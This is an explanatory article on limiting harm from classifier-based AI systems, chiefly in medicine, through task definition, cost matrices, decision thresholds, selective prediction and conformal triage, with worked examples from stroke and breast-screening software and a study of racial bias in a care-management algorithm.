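# Limiting harm by how an AI system's task and outputs are defined

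## What does it mean to define an AI system's task and outputs?

Many AI systems take in a case, such as an X-ray, a loan application or an insurance claim, and return a score or a label. The effect of that output depends on how people set up the system and use its results. Defining the system's task means writing down what information it may use, which answers it may give, and what people do with each answer.

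A model might give each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) a suspicion score. A hospital could use the score to sort the reading queue, so that radiologists see the most suspicious images first. It could refer every woman with a high score for further tests. It could clear every woman with a low score without a radiologist looking at her images. Or it could use the score as the final diagnosis for everyone. The model is the same in all four uses, but its errors affect different people and do different amounts of harm.

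The same AI program can be given different tasks. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. Five of the studies used the same version of one program, Transpara 1.7.0, in different ways. In a Spanish clinic, it only showed marks and scores to the two radiologists already reading the images. In a Danish simulation, it replaced one of two readers. In a Swedish trial, its score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Another Swedish team simulated letting it clear every examination that scored 3 or less out of 10, which they expected to be about half of them. A second Danish simulation had it clear low-scoring examinations and automatically recall the women with the highest scores. Several of the 13 studies, some using other products, also measured an AI working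 alone. The reviewers excluded those results from their pooled figures because they saw no direct equivalent in clinical practice.

So a claim that "the model is safe" is incomplete unless it specifies the use. What evidence does each use require, and what evidence becomes unnecessary when the use is narrower?

### The five parts of a task definition

A complete definition settles five things:

1. which inputs the system accepts;
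2. which outputs it may give (the complete list is its output set);
3. what action follows each output;
4. who reviews the output, if anyone does;
5. what happens to everyone else, meaning the cases the system does not accept and the people it does not flag.

All five are written down for ContaCT, a stroke program made by Viz.ai. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in February 2018, and the consultancy Innolitics keeps a copy of the decision summary. ContaCT accepts CT angiograms, which are scans that show blood vessels using contrast dye, from patients over 22 who are being assessed for stroke. It filters out scans that are incomplete or technically poor. Its only output is a notification that a large vessel in the brain may be blocked; otherwise it sends nothing. The notification goes to a stroke specialist's phone with a compressed preview. The specialist must then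 open the full-quality images and talk to the treating physician before making any decision about care. Radiologists still read every scan as they would without the software.

ContaCT runs in parallel with the usual pathway, which is what would happen to a case without the AI system. The FDA relied heavily on this in its reasoning. When ContaCT correctly spots a blockage, a specialist gets involved sooner. A false alarm takes a little of the specialist's time. When it misses a blockage, nobody gets a message and the radiologist reads the scan as usual, so the FDA concluded that the patient is no worse off than before. That is true only while radiologists keep reading scans as they did before the software arrived. The FDA itself listed two ways this could fail: notifications might push other patients' images down the queue, and clinicians might start treating the notification as a diagnosis.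 The US regulation for this class of software, which FindLaw reproduces, therefore describes a device that removes no case from the reading queue and does not point to any spot on the image.

The fifth part is easy to forget because the people it covers never appear in the system's own results. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, show how much it can matter. In the UK's national screening programme, two people read each mammogram, and a further step called arbitration settles disagreements. The researchers took the records of 50,000 women and replaced the second reader with an AI from Google. The AI could not be used for 8.7% of the women, for reasons such as having implants or having more or fewer than the standard four images. Those women would still need two human readers, and counting them cut the saving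 in human readings from 50% to 46%.

The same study shows how much the fourth part, review, can matter. Its two screening centres used the same model with the same outputs, but one sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every recall. Introducing the AI raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at the first centre and by 22% at the second.

Medical researchers have turned most of this into reporting rules. Under the 2020 CONSORT-AI guideline, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, a trial report should state the criteria for accepting input data, how poor-quality data were handled, what the system's output was, who its intended users were, and how the output fed into decisions. The guideline covers intended use because the same AI could replace part of a clinical decision, support it, or settle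 a disagreement about it.

### Counting the errors

Most of these models produce a score on a scale, so someone has to choose a decision threshold, the point at which the output changes. ContaCT measures how far the dye fills the large vessels of the brain and sends a notification when the filled length is shorter than 60 millimetres. Raising this threshold catches more blockages but also causes more false alarms.

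Once the threshold is fixed, one can count a test's correct and incorrect results. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test leaves unflagged. Both are calculated from people whose true condition is already known, but a doctor with a new result doesn't yet know whether the patient has the condition. The doctor wants the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition, or the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged people who don't. These two values also depend on prevalence, the share of all people tested who have the condition.

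Suppose 10,000 people go through a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 1% of them are ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. Eleven of every twelve flagged people are healthy, even though the test is "90% accurate" by either measure. The negative predictive value is 8,910 out of 8,920, or 99.9%.

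That second figure deserves the most suspicion, even though it looks excellent. The test still misses a tenth of the ill people. A test that flagged nobody would miss all 100 of them and still have a negative predictive value of 99.0% here, so a useless test and a perfect one differ by only about one percentage point on this measure.

Real screening data show the same pattern. Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran a later version of Transpara on 26,693 mammograms and checked the results against a cancer registry after one year. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* reports that when only the "elevated risk" category counted as a flag, the AI caught 74.4% of the cancers and had a negative predictive value of 99.8%. When "intermediate risk" also counted, the AI caught 94.0% of the cancers but flagged 41.8% of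 all examinations, while the radiologists had recalled 7.2%. The negative predictive value rose only to 99.9%, so on that measure alone the two settings look almost the same.

Prevalence also affects the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 scans, about half of which showed a blockage, and found a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. At that prevalence, roughly 89% of notifications would be right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 48% would be right if one scan in ten showed a blockage, and about 8% if one in a hundred did. Including many ill people in a test set is a sensible way to measure sensitivity without collecting an enormous number of scans, but the results are a poor guide to how many alarms will be false on an ordinary day. Sossavi and colleagues put the typical prevalence in European breast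 screening at 0.5%, which is lower than in any of these examples.

A test's sensitivity and specificity vary more than people tend to assume. They depend on the setting and on how people use the test, according to *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019), and also on what counts as a case. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the two human readers had a sensitivity of 48% after arbitration when the researchers followed the women for 39 months and included cancers that surfaced between screenings or at the next round. For cancers that the original screening had found, their sensitivity was 92.6%.

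### Triage, rule-out, abstention and deferral

The four main ways to keep an AI system from deciding everything are triage, rule-out, abstention and deferral. Triage changes the order or urgency in which people review cases, but they still review every case. Rule-out clears a case as negative without human review. Abstention is an output by which the system declines to answer a case. Deferral passes a case to a named person or process to decide.

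Abstention (declining to answer) and deferral (handing the case to someone else) are often used together, but they are separate design choices. If a system declines to answer and nobody else takes the case, the abstention protects no one.

"Triage" is the most confusing term, because the literature uses it for nearly opposite things. The FDA's *Product Classification* uses it narrowly, for software that prioritises cases and sends notifications but gives no other information from its image analysis. Korevaar and colleagues use "triage test" for a test that comes before other tests and lets some patients skip them. Sossavi and colleagues use "triage" both for the Swedish trial in which every examination was read and for schemes in which the AI clears cases alone.

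On September 2, 2026, the German company Vara announced European certification for a product it calls "Autonomous Triage", according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). The product reports clearly normal mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. This is rule-out, although the name could lead a buyer to expect a tool that only reorders the reading queue. Vara pairs the product with monitoring software that returns a site to full radiologist reading when performance signals leave set limits. This fallback is only useful if the site still has enough radiologists to do the reading.

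### Evidence for a stated use

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Korevaar and colleagues propose a method for deciding how good a test has to be for its use. The first step is to describe the existing pathway and the test's place in it. The next is to trace the consequences of each kind of error, and only then to set the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity.

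In their worked example, a doctor wants to know which children with sore throats have a streptococcal infection and need antibiotics. Of 100 such children, 35 would have the infection. Experts wanted a sensitivity of at least 80% to 90%, and at 85%, about 30 of the 35 would get antibiotics. At the time, 60 or more of every 100 children were getting antibiotics, and the researchers wanted no more than 40 to get them. That leaves room for 10 unnecessary prescriptions among the 65 uninfected children, which means a specificity of about 85%. The researchers then tested several existing scoring rules against the two limits, and none passed with enough statistical certainty.

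The limits are quite different if a negative result means that nobody looks further. For that use, Korevaar and colleagues suggest that a test with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity could be useful. It would spare 30% of healthy people further testing and miss one in every thousand ill people. *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* (2024) describes a system for clearing mammography cases whose developers likewise aimed for 99% sensitivity when they set its threshold. The 90% test in the table above would fall far short of that, but it might still be good enough to sort a queue.

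ContaCT shows how a maker can reduce the evidence it needs by defining a narrower task for its device. Viz.ai had to show that its notifications were reasonably accurate and arrived sooner than the usual phone call from a radiologist. Among the 44 correctly flagged patients whose records included the time of that call, the notification took 7 minutes on average and the call took 59. Only 85 of the 300 reports recorded a time, which could bias the comparison, but the notification would probably still be faster even if the 51-minute difference were considerably overstated. Viz.ai did not have to run a reader study, in which doctors interpret scans with and without the software, because, according to the FDA's summary, the device has no diagnostic output other than the notification.

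With a sensitivity of 87.8%, the software misses about one blockage in eight. That was acceptable in 2018 because a radiologist would read those scans anyway. A hospital that let the same software clear scans by itself would need evidence that Viz.ai never had to collect for the original use.

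## How far can the list of permitted outputs limit harm?

Designers who want to limit an AI system's harm often start by shortening the list of answers it may give and attaching only mild actions to those that remain. For example, a system that can only move a case up a queue cannot order an operation. Decision theory offers a way to work out how much protection this provides.

The basic tool is a cost matrix, a table with one row for each output and one column for each true state of the case. Each cell records the harm that results when the system gives that output for a case in that state. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treats making a prediction as acting as if the prediction were true, so each cell measures the harm of an action. That harm can be lost money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

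Write o for an output, a(o) for the action it triggers and s for the true state. C(a(o), s) is the cost of taking that action in that state, and P(o, s) is the share of cases in which that output and that state occur together. The expected harm per case is then

H = Σ P(o, s) × C(a(o), s),

where the sum runs over every pair of output and state. The same sum works on plain counts. As *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) explains, one multiplies the number of cases in each cell by the cost of that cell and adds up the results.

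If the system cannot give an output, P(o, s) is zero for that output in every state, and its errors drop out of the sum. The harm in a single case also cannot exceed the largest entry left in the matrix. For example, if the worst result of any permitted output is an unnecessary referral, a wrong answer can do no more harm than that. This limit holds whatever the model's accuracy, even if it answers at random.

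But lowering the maximum possible harm does not guarantee less harm overall, because the cases that would have received the removed output now get a different one. Suppose a test answers "ill" or "well" and someone removes "ill". The false alarms disappear, but every ill person is now told nothing is wrong. Elkan points out that an output is useless if some other output does no more harm, whatever the true situation, so removing it does no damage. Most other outputs are the best choice in at least some cases, and a decision-maker with accurate probabilities can only do worse without them. Removing one of these is therefore justified only if the system's probabilities are too unreliable in the cases where that output would do the most damage.

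### Four uses of the same test

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 people are ill, and the test misses 10 of them and raises 990 false alarms. The table below scores the harm of these errors under four uses of the test, with one point equal to the harm of one unnecessary referral. The other scores are illustrative, and all scores measure harm beyond that of the usual pathway.

| Use | The 10 missed patients | The 990 false alarms | Worst harm in one case | Total harm |
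|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the queue | A doctor reads their cases later (5 points each) | A doctor reads their cases ahead of others (0.1 each) | 5 | 149 |
| Refer flagged people | They stay on the usual pathway (0) | They have an unnecessary referral (1 each) | 1 | 990 |
| Clear unflagged people | Nobody looks at their cases (200 each) | A doctor reads their cases, as without the system (0) | 200 | 2,000 |
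| Make the final decision | They hear that they are well (200 each) | They have treatment they do not need (20 each) | 200 | 21,800 |

The ceiling separates the two milder uses from the two more dangerous ones, but it is a poor guide to total harm within each pair. Referral has the lowest ceiling, yet its total harm is more than six times that of sorting the queue. Clearing cases and making the final decision have the same ceiling, but their totals differ more than tenfold because of what happens to healthy people who are flagged.

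The figure of 2,000 points for clearing cases is right only if doctors would have found all ten missed patients. They probably wouldn't have. The British screening data of Warren and colleagues showed that human readers miss many cases too. If doctors would have found five of the ten, clearing cases adds five missed patients and 1,000 points.

### What the ceiling depends on

In the table, each output triggers only the action written beside it. In practice, an output usually reaches a person, who may do any of several things with it. The harm from an output is then an average over what people actually do, and the upper limit is the harm from the worst thing anyone does on seeing it, regardless of the instructions in the manual.

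Suppose the system sorting the queue marks the ten missed patients as "routine". For one of them, a busy doctor takes "routine" to mean "healthy" and sends the patient home without a proper look. The harm to that patient is now 200 points instead of 5, which raises the total from 149 to 344. The worst harm in one case rises to 200, the same as if the system had cleared the case by itself.

The wording of an output can make this more likely. "Routine" describes a place in the queue, but a reader can easily take it for a medical finding. A three-colour signal leaves the reader to decide what amber means. A maker can word the outputs more carefully, or have the system send nothing for unflagged cases, but people can also draw conclusions from receiving nothing.

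This is a problem for the referral row, where the ten missed patients are no worse off because doctors go on looking after unflagged people exactly as before. One person in 100 is ill before the test, but only one in 892 among the people it doesn't flag. A doctor who knows this has good reason to spend less time on unflagged people, and a manager has good reason to move staff elsewhere. The better the system is, the stronger these reasons are to cut back the usual pathway, which was supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

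Suppose doctors would once have found eight of the ten missed patients, and now find only four. Four more missed patients at 200 points each add 800 points, raising the total for referral from 990 to 1,790. The count of the system's errors would not change, since the system still misses the same ten people.

Doing nothing also gives up the value of the system's correct answers, which the table leaves out. Examples are the 90 ill people it finds, or the 8,910 readings of healthy people that it saves when it clears cases. Elkan recommends thinking in benefits as well as costs and warns that every entry in the matrix must be measured from the same baseline. The baseline is easy to get wrong. For example, the matrix supplied with a well-known set of German credit data assigns a bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for either correct decision.

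Elkan tests the matrix on a bank with one customer of each of these four kinds. The bank earns 1 from the good borrower and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. Another bank lends to four good customers and gains 4. The banks' results differ by 8, but the matrix gives them costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. This happens because the matrix uses different starting points, measuring good customers as if the bank already had their profit and bad customers as if it had not yet lent anything. Someone evaluating an AI system can make the same mistake by counting all the harm from its errors but none of the harm from delays and missed diagnoses in the existing process.

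One safeguard is to compare the system with two crude alternatives, acting on everyone and acting on no one. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), a paper on screening for opioid misuse, counts a classifier as clinically valuable only when it beats both. In the running example, if nobody else is looking for the illness, using the test instead of referring no one finds 90 ill people and causes 990 unnecessary referrals, or 11 for each person found. Referring everyone would find the other 10 people and cause 8,910 more unnecessary referrals, or 891 for each additional person found. The test is therefore the best of the three options only if finding one ill person is worth between 11 and 891 unnecessary referrals.

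Finally, the ceiling limits the harm in each case, but small harms add up. A national programme that used this test on two million people a year would cause 198,000 unnecessary referrals. A healthy person who takes the test ten times has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent, but a single model's errors probably aren't. A model that mistakes some harmless feature for disease is likely to do it again the next year, and every hospital that uses the same model will tend to make the same mistake, so the harm falls repeatedly on the same people.

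### Merging grades into categories

Another way to shorten the list of outputs is to make the categories coarser. Eye doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. A system could report one of these five grades, or it could report only "refer" for moderate disease and worse and "do not refer" for the rest. The first autonomous system for this disease uses the same threshold.

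With five grades there are 20 possible errors, because each true grade has four wrong answers. If "none" is merged with "mild", and the three worst grades are merged with each other, confusing grades within a group no longer counts as an error. That removes 8 of the 20. The other 12 confuse a grade in one group with a grade in the other, so they still count.

Suppose a model grades 1,000 people and gets 200 of them wrong. In 60 cases it confuses "none" with "mild", in 50 it confuses the three worst grades with each other, and in 90 it puts the person on the wrong side of the boundary between these two groups. Merging the grades within each group cuts the error rate from 20% to 9% without any change to the model.

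Whether merging the grades reduces harm depends on how they were used. If everyone with moderate disease or worse went to the same clinic with the same urgency, the 50 errors among them were already harmless, and merging only removes them from the statistics. If the clinic saw patients with proliferative disease within days and those with moderate disease within months, the errors did matter. Merging removes them, but someone at the clinic then has to sort the referrals by urgency and will make errors too.

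Errors across the referral boundary become more serious when there are only two categories. If a five-grade system calls moderate disease "mild", it is off by one grade, and a doctor who sees "mild" might well book an early check-up. In a two-category system, the same patient gets "do not refer", just like someone with healthy eyes. The two-category error rate also counts a missed case of moderate disease the same as a missed case of proliferative disease, although the second patient is much closer to losing their sight.

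Someone also has to decide where "refer" begins. If a model gives a probability p that the patient has the disease, referring is the cheaper choice when p times the cost of a miss is greater than (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging this gives a formula that appears in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020):

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

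The threshold is 50% only if the two errors are equally bad. In an example from *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026), a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. It can therefore be right to act on the less likely possibility, as in Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the values that a threshold implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 5% the ratio is about 19, and at 30% it is about 2.33, according to *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*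 (2026). Moving the threshold from 30% to 5% therefore makes a missed cancer count about eight times as heavily. Technical knowledge about the model cannot settle which ratio is right, so a maker that fixes the threshold and provides only the category is making a value judgement on behalf of every patient.

The person who receives the category can't easily undo that judgement, because the information needed is gone. Elkan's figures for card payments illustrate this. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $10 payment only if the chance is above about 40%. An employee needs the probability to apply both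 rules, and the label "suspicious" could mean a 5% chance or a 90% chance.

Doctors face the same difficulty. A biopsy is more dangerous for a frail patient than for a strong one, so a frail patient may reasonably want a higher threshold for having one. The doctor can't apply that threshold if the system outputs only "refer". Showing the probability next to the category would help if the probability is accurate, but it would also give people more to misread, and preventing misreading was one purpose of the coarse categories.

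### A narrow category that names the wrong thing

Someone also chooses the true states that form the columns of the cost matrix, and a poor choice can do a lot of harm even when there are few outputs and the actions are mild.

American health systems use prediction software to pick patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year in the late 2010s. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

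The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified for the programme patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. Everyone else kept their ordinary care. In a cost matrix this looks like one of the safest uses, because the worst error leaves a sick patient with the care they would have had anyway.

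The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, although it was supposed to measure how much care the patient needed. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system.

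As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, even though the software did not use race as an input. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

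The software showed little racial bias when measured against cost, but a lot when measured against illness. If the columns of a cost matrix contain the wrong states, filling in the cells carefully won't reveal this kind of mistake. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validation wouldn't have caught it either, because cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it reliably.

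Human review did little to correct the problem, even though doctors had access to patients' records and a prompt to think about each case. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random at each level of the score would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level would have given 26.9%. Doctors' judgement does not explain the whole shortfall, because administrative rules also affected who enrolled.

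Changing the target of the prediction worked much better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data, one to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the cost model and 26.7% in the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group also accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1% instead of 16.5%) and a larger share of all active chronic conditions (14.8% instead of 10.5%).

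The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined health and cost reduced this difference by 84%, to 7,758, without requiring any change to the form of the output or the actions attached to it.

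The study had some effect outside the company. Its researchers offered other developers free help with removing bias, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software as Impact Pro. They told the company to either show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the regulators' objection to judging current patients by past spending.

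*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for catching such problems by comparing possible targets before anyone builds the full model. On the cost-and-need problem, a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target.

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", based on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. In a January 2025 letter about the rule, HHS stressed that its civil rights office regulates how providers use these tools, while other agencies regulate the tools themselves. Providers had to comply by May 1, 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the department's enforcement plans as unclear.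 A court has since struck down parts of the rule that concern gender identity, but the void sections listed by the Federal Register (2026) do not include the one on decision tools.

In July 2026 HHS (2026) ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the old regulations covered conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination. The care-management software did not use race and predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so intent would be very hard to show, and a similar case would probably fail under the revised regulations.

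## How does a classifier abstain, and what can be guaranteed when it does?

A system with a shortened list of outputs still gives one of the remaining answers in every case. Designers can also reduce harm by adding a "no answer" output. A classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list, can then answer the cases it is likely to get right and abstain on the rest, which is called selective prediction. This is easier to analyse for classifiers than for language models that write free text, because with fixed labels there is little dispute about what counts as an answer.

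### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best possible rule for deciding when to abstain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and d for an abstention. If the most likely label has probability p, answering with it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, the chance of being wrong. The classifier should therefore answer only when 1 − p is at most d, or equivalently when its confidence p is at least 1 − d.

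For example, if handing a case to a doctor is one twentieth as bad as a wrong answer, d is 0.05, and the classifier should answer only when it is at least 95% confident. If there are only two labels and d is above 0.5, it should never abstain, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 50%.

When some errors are worse than others, the same reasoning gives each answer its own threshold. In the earlier table, the penalty was 200 points for telling an ill person that they were well and 20 points for treating a healthy person. Suppose the penalty for asking a doctor to review a case is 1 point. The system should then answer "ill" only if the probability of illness is at least 95%, since a 5% chance of a 20-point penalty is an expected penalty of 1 point. It should answer "well" only if the probability of illness is at most 0.5%, since a 0.5% chance of a 200-point penalty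 is also an expected penalty of 1 point. A doctor should review every case in between.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the estimated probabilities are correct. The paper reports better results on remote-sensing images from giving each class a separate threshold.

The rule also needs a value for d, which people often can't supply. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to its driver, where it is hard to quantify the harm of either an error or a handover. Designers can instead set the highest error rate they will accept and have the classifier answer as many cases as possible within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this approach with the one that uses d.

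### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases a selective system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A classifier that answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define both with a selection function g, which in the simplest case is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and E stands for the average over all cases, then

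coverage = E[g] and selective risk = E[ℓ × g] ÷ E[g].

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their network misclassified 6.46% of the photographs when it answered every case. They then set limits on the error rate and tested each limit on about 5,000 photographs. The table shows some of their results, scaled to 10,000 photographs.

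| Limit on error rate | Answered | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 646 | 0 |
| 5% | 9,596 | 466 | 404 |
| 3% | 8,966 | 234 | 1,034 |
| 2% | 8,466 | 126 | 1,534 |
| 1% | 7,856 | 72 | 2,144 |

The first abstentions are the most useful. At the 5% limit, the network withholds 404 answers, about 180 of which would have been wrong. Lowering the limit from 2% to 1% makes it withhold another 610, all of which a person would have to look at, but only about 54 of those would have been wrong.

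The system has to give up fewer good answers when its confidence score ranks the cases better. The scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, as long as wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. The simplest score is the highest probability that the network gives to any label. Another method runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much its output varies. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that the two scores did almost equally well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with many more categories, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with the simple score and more than 20% with the other.

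Requiring a system to make no errors can force it to abstain on every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an unusually favourable setting, in which one of the rules the system could learn is perfect. The system can then avoid all errors by keeping every rule that fits its training data and answering only where these rules all agree. But even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener found data on which any system guaranteed to make no errors would have to abstain on everything.

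### Certifying a threshold

A low error rate on one set of test cases may be luck. To guarantee anything about future cases, designers need held-out data (labelled cases not used in training) and a calculation of how far the error rate on those cases could differ from the true rate by chance.

The calculation is simplest when the designers fix the threshold in advance and the classifier makes no errors on the n cases it accepts. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 accepted cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free cases. If the classifier makes one error, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 accepted cases instead of 299. Abstentions don't count towards these totals, so a classifier that abstains on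 half of its cases needs about twice as many labelled cases.

Designers usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one with the most coverage, but each extra try raises the chance that a threshold looks good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method accounts for this. It sorts the held-out cases by confidence, starts with a threshold in the middle and counts the errors among the cases above it. It then calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. If this upper bound is within the limit, the method tries a lower threshold, and if not, a higher one.

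Each try halves the remaining range, so 5,000 held-out cases take 13 tries. The method divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of tries, which in the error-free example would raise the number of accepted cases needed from 299 to 554. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, with a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was wrong. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

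A common shortcut is to skip the upper bound and choose a threshold at which the observed error rate is within the limit. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this with 200 held-out cases and a limit of 5%. The error rate on new cases exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were to begin with. With certified thresholds, the error rate never exceeded the limit, but the classifier answered fewer than 1% of cases. With the shortcut, it answered between 17% and 85% of cases, which 200 held-out cases were too few to justify.

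The formula for the upper bound also affects whether a threshold can be certified. With 200 held-out cases, a 10% error limit and a 10% chance of failure, the exact bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use can certify a threshold after 73 accepted cases without an error. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser formula, would need 380, so it could not certify even a perfect classifier. No formula can make up for a weak model, however. Zhou and Wang also tested models that detect machine faults from sound, and with error limits of 20% or less, every certified threshold led to abstention on nearly all recordings.

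### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a classifier output a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The designers choose how often the set must contain the true label. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the method, which works as follows:

1. Choose an error level α, the share of cases in which the set may leave out the true label. For 90% coverage, α is 0.10.
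2. Set aside some labelled cases that the model did not see in training, for example 500. These are the calibration cases.
3. Give each calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
4. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 500 cases, this is the 451st. Suppose it is 0.8.
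5. For a new case, include every label that would have a score of 0.8 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 20%.

In selective prediction, "coverage" is the share of cases that the system answers, but in conformal prediction it is the share of prediction sets that contain the true label.

The guarantee comes from counting positions. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, the sets from a poor model will be useless. If the scores are random noise, for example, each set is a random collection of labels large enough to contain the true one 90% of the time.

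A system can treat a set with one label as an answer and any other set as an abstention. The 90% guarantee applies to all cases together, not to the answers alone. Suppose there are two possible labels and 1,000 cases, and half of the sets contain both labels while the other half contain one. The sets with both labels always include the correct one, so all 100 of the permitted misses could fall among the 500 answers, making a fifth of them wrong.

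### Conformal triage

Conformal triage sorts cases into low risk, high risk and uncertain. One version avoids the problem just described by setting a minimum negative predictive value for the low-risk group and a separate minimum positive predictive value for the high-risk group. The designers use calibration cases to find thresholds that meet both targets, and the system abstains on cases between the thresholds. If a hospital clears the low-risk group without review, it is using the system for rule-out rather than triage, despite the name.

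In 2024, researchers demonstrated this on a model that detects bleeding and other serious abnormalities in head CT scans. They used 3,000 of 9,122 consecutive scans from Massachusetts General Hospital to set up the method. With targets of 90% positive predictive value and 95% negative predictive value, the system abstained on 14% of scans. It raised 8 false alarms, compared with 233 for a single threshold with a 95% negative predictive value.

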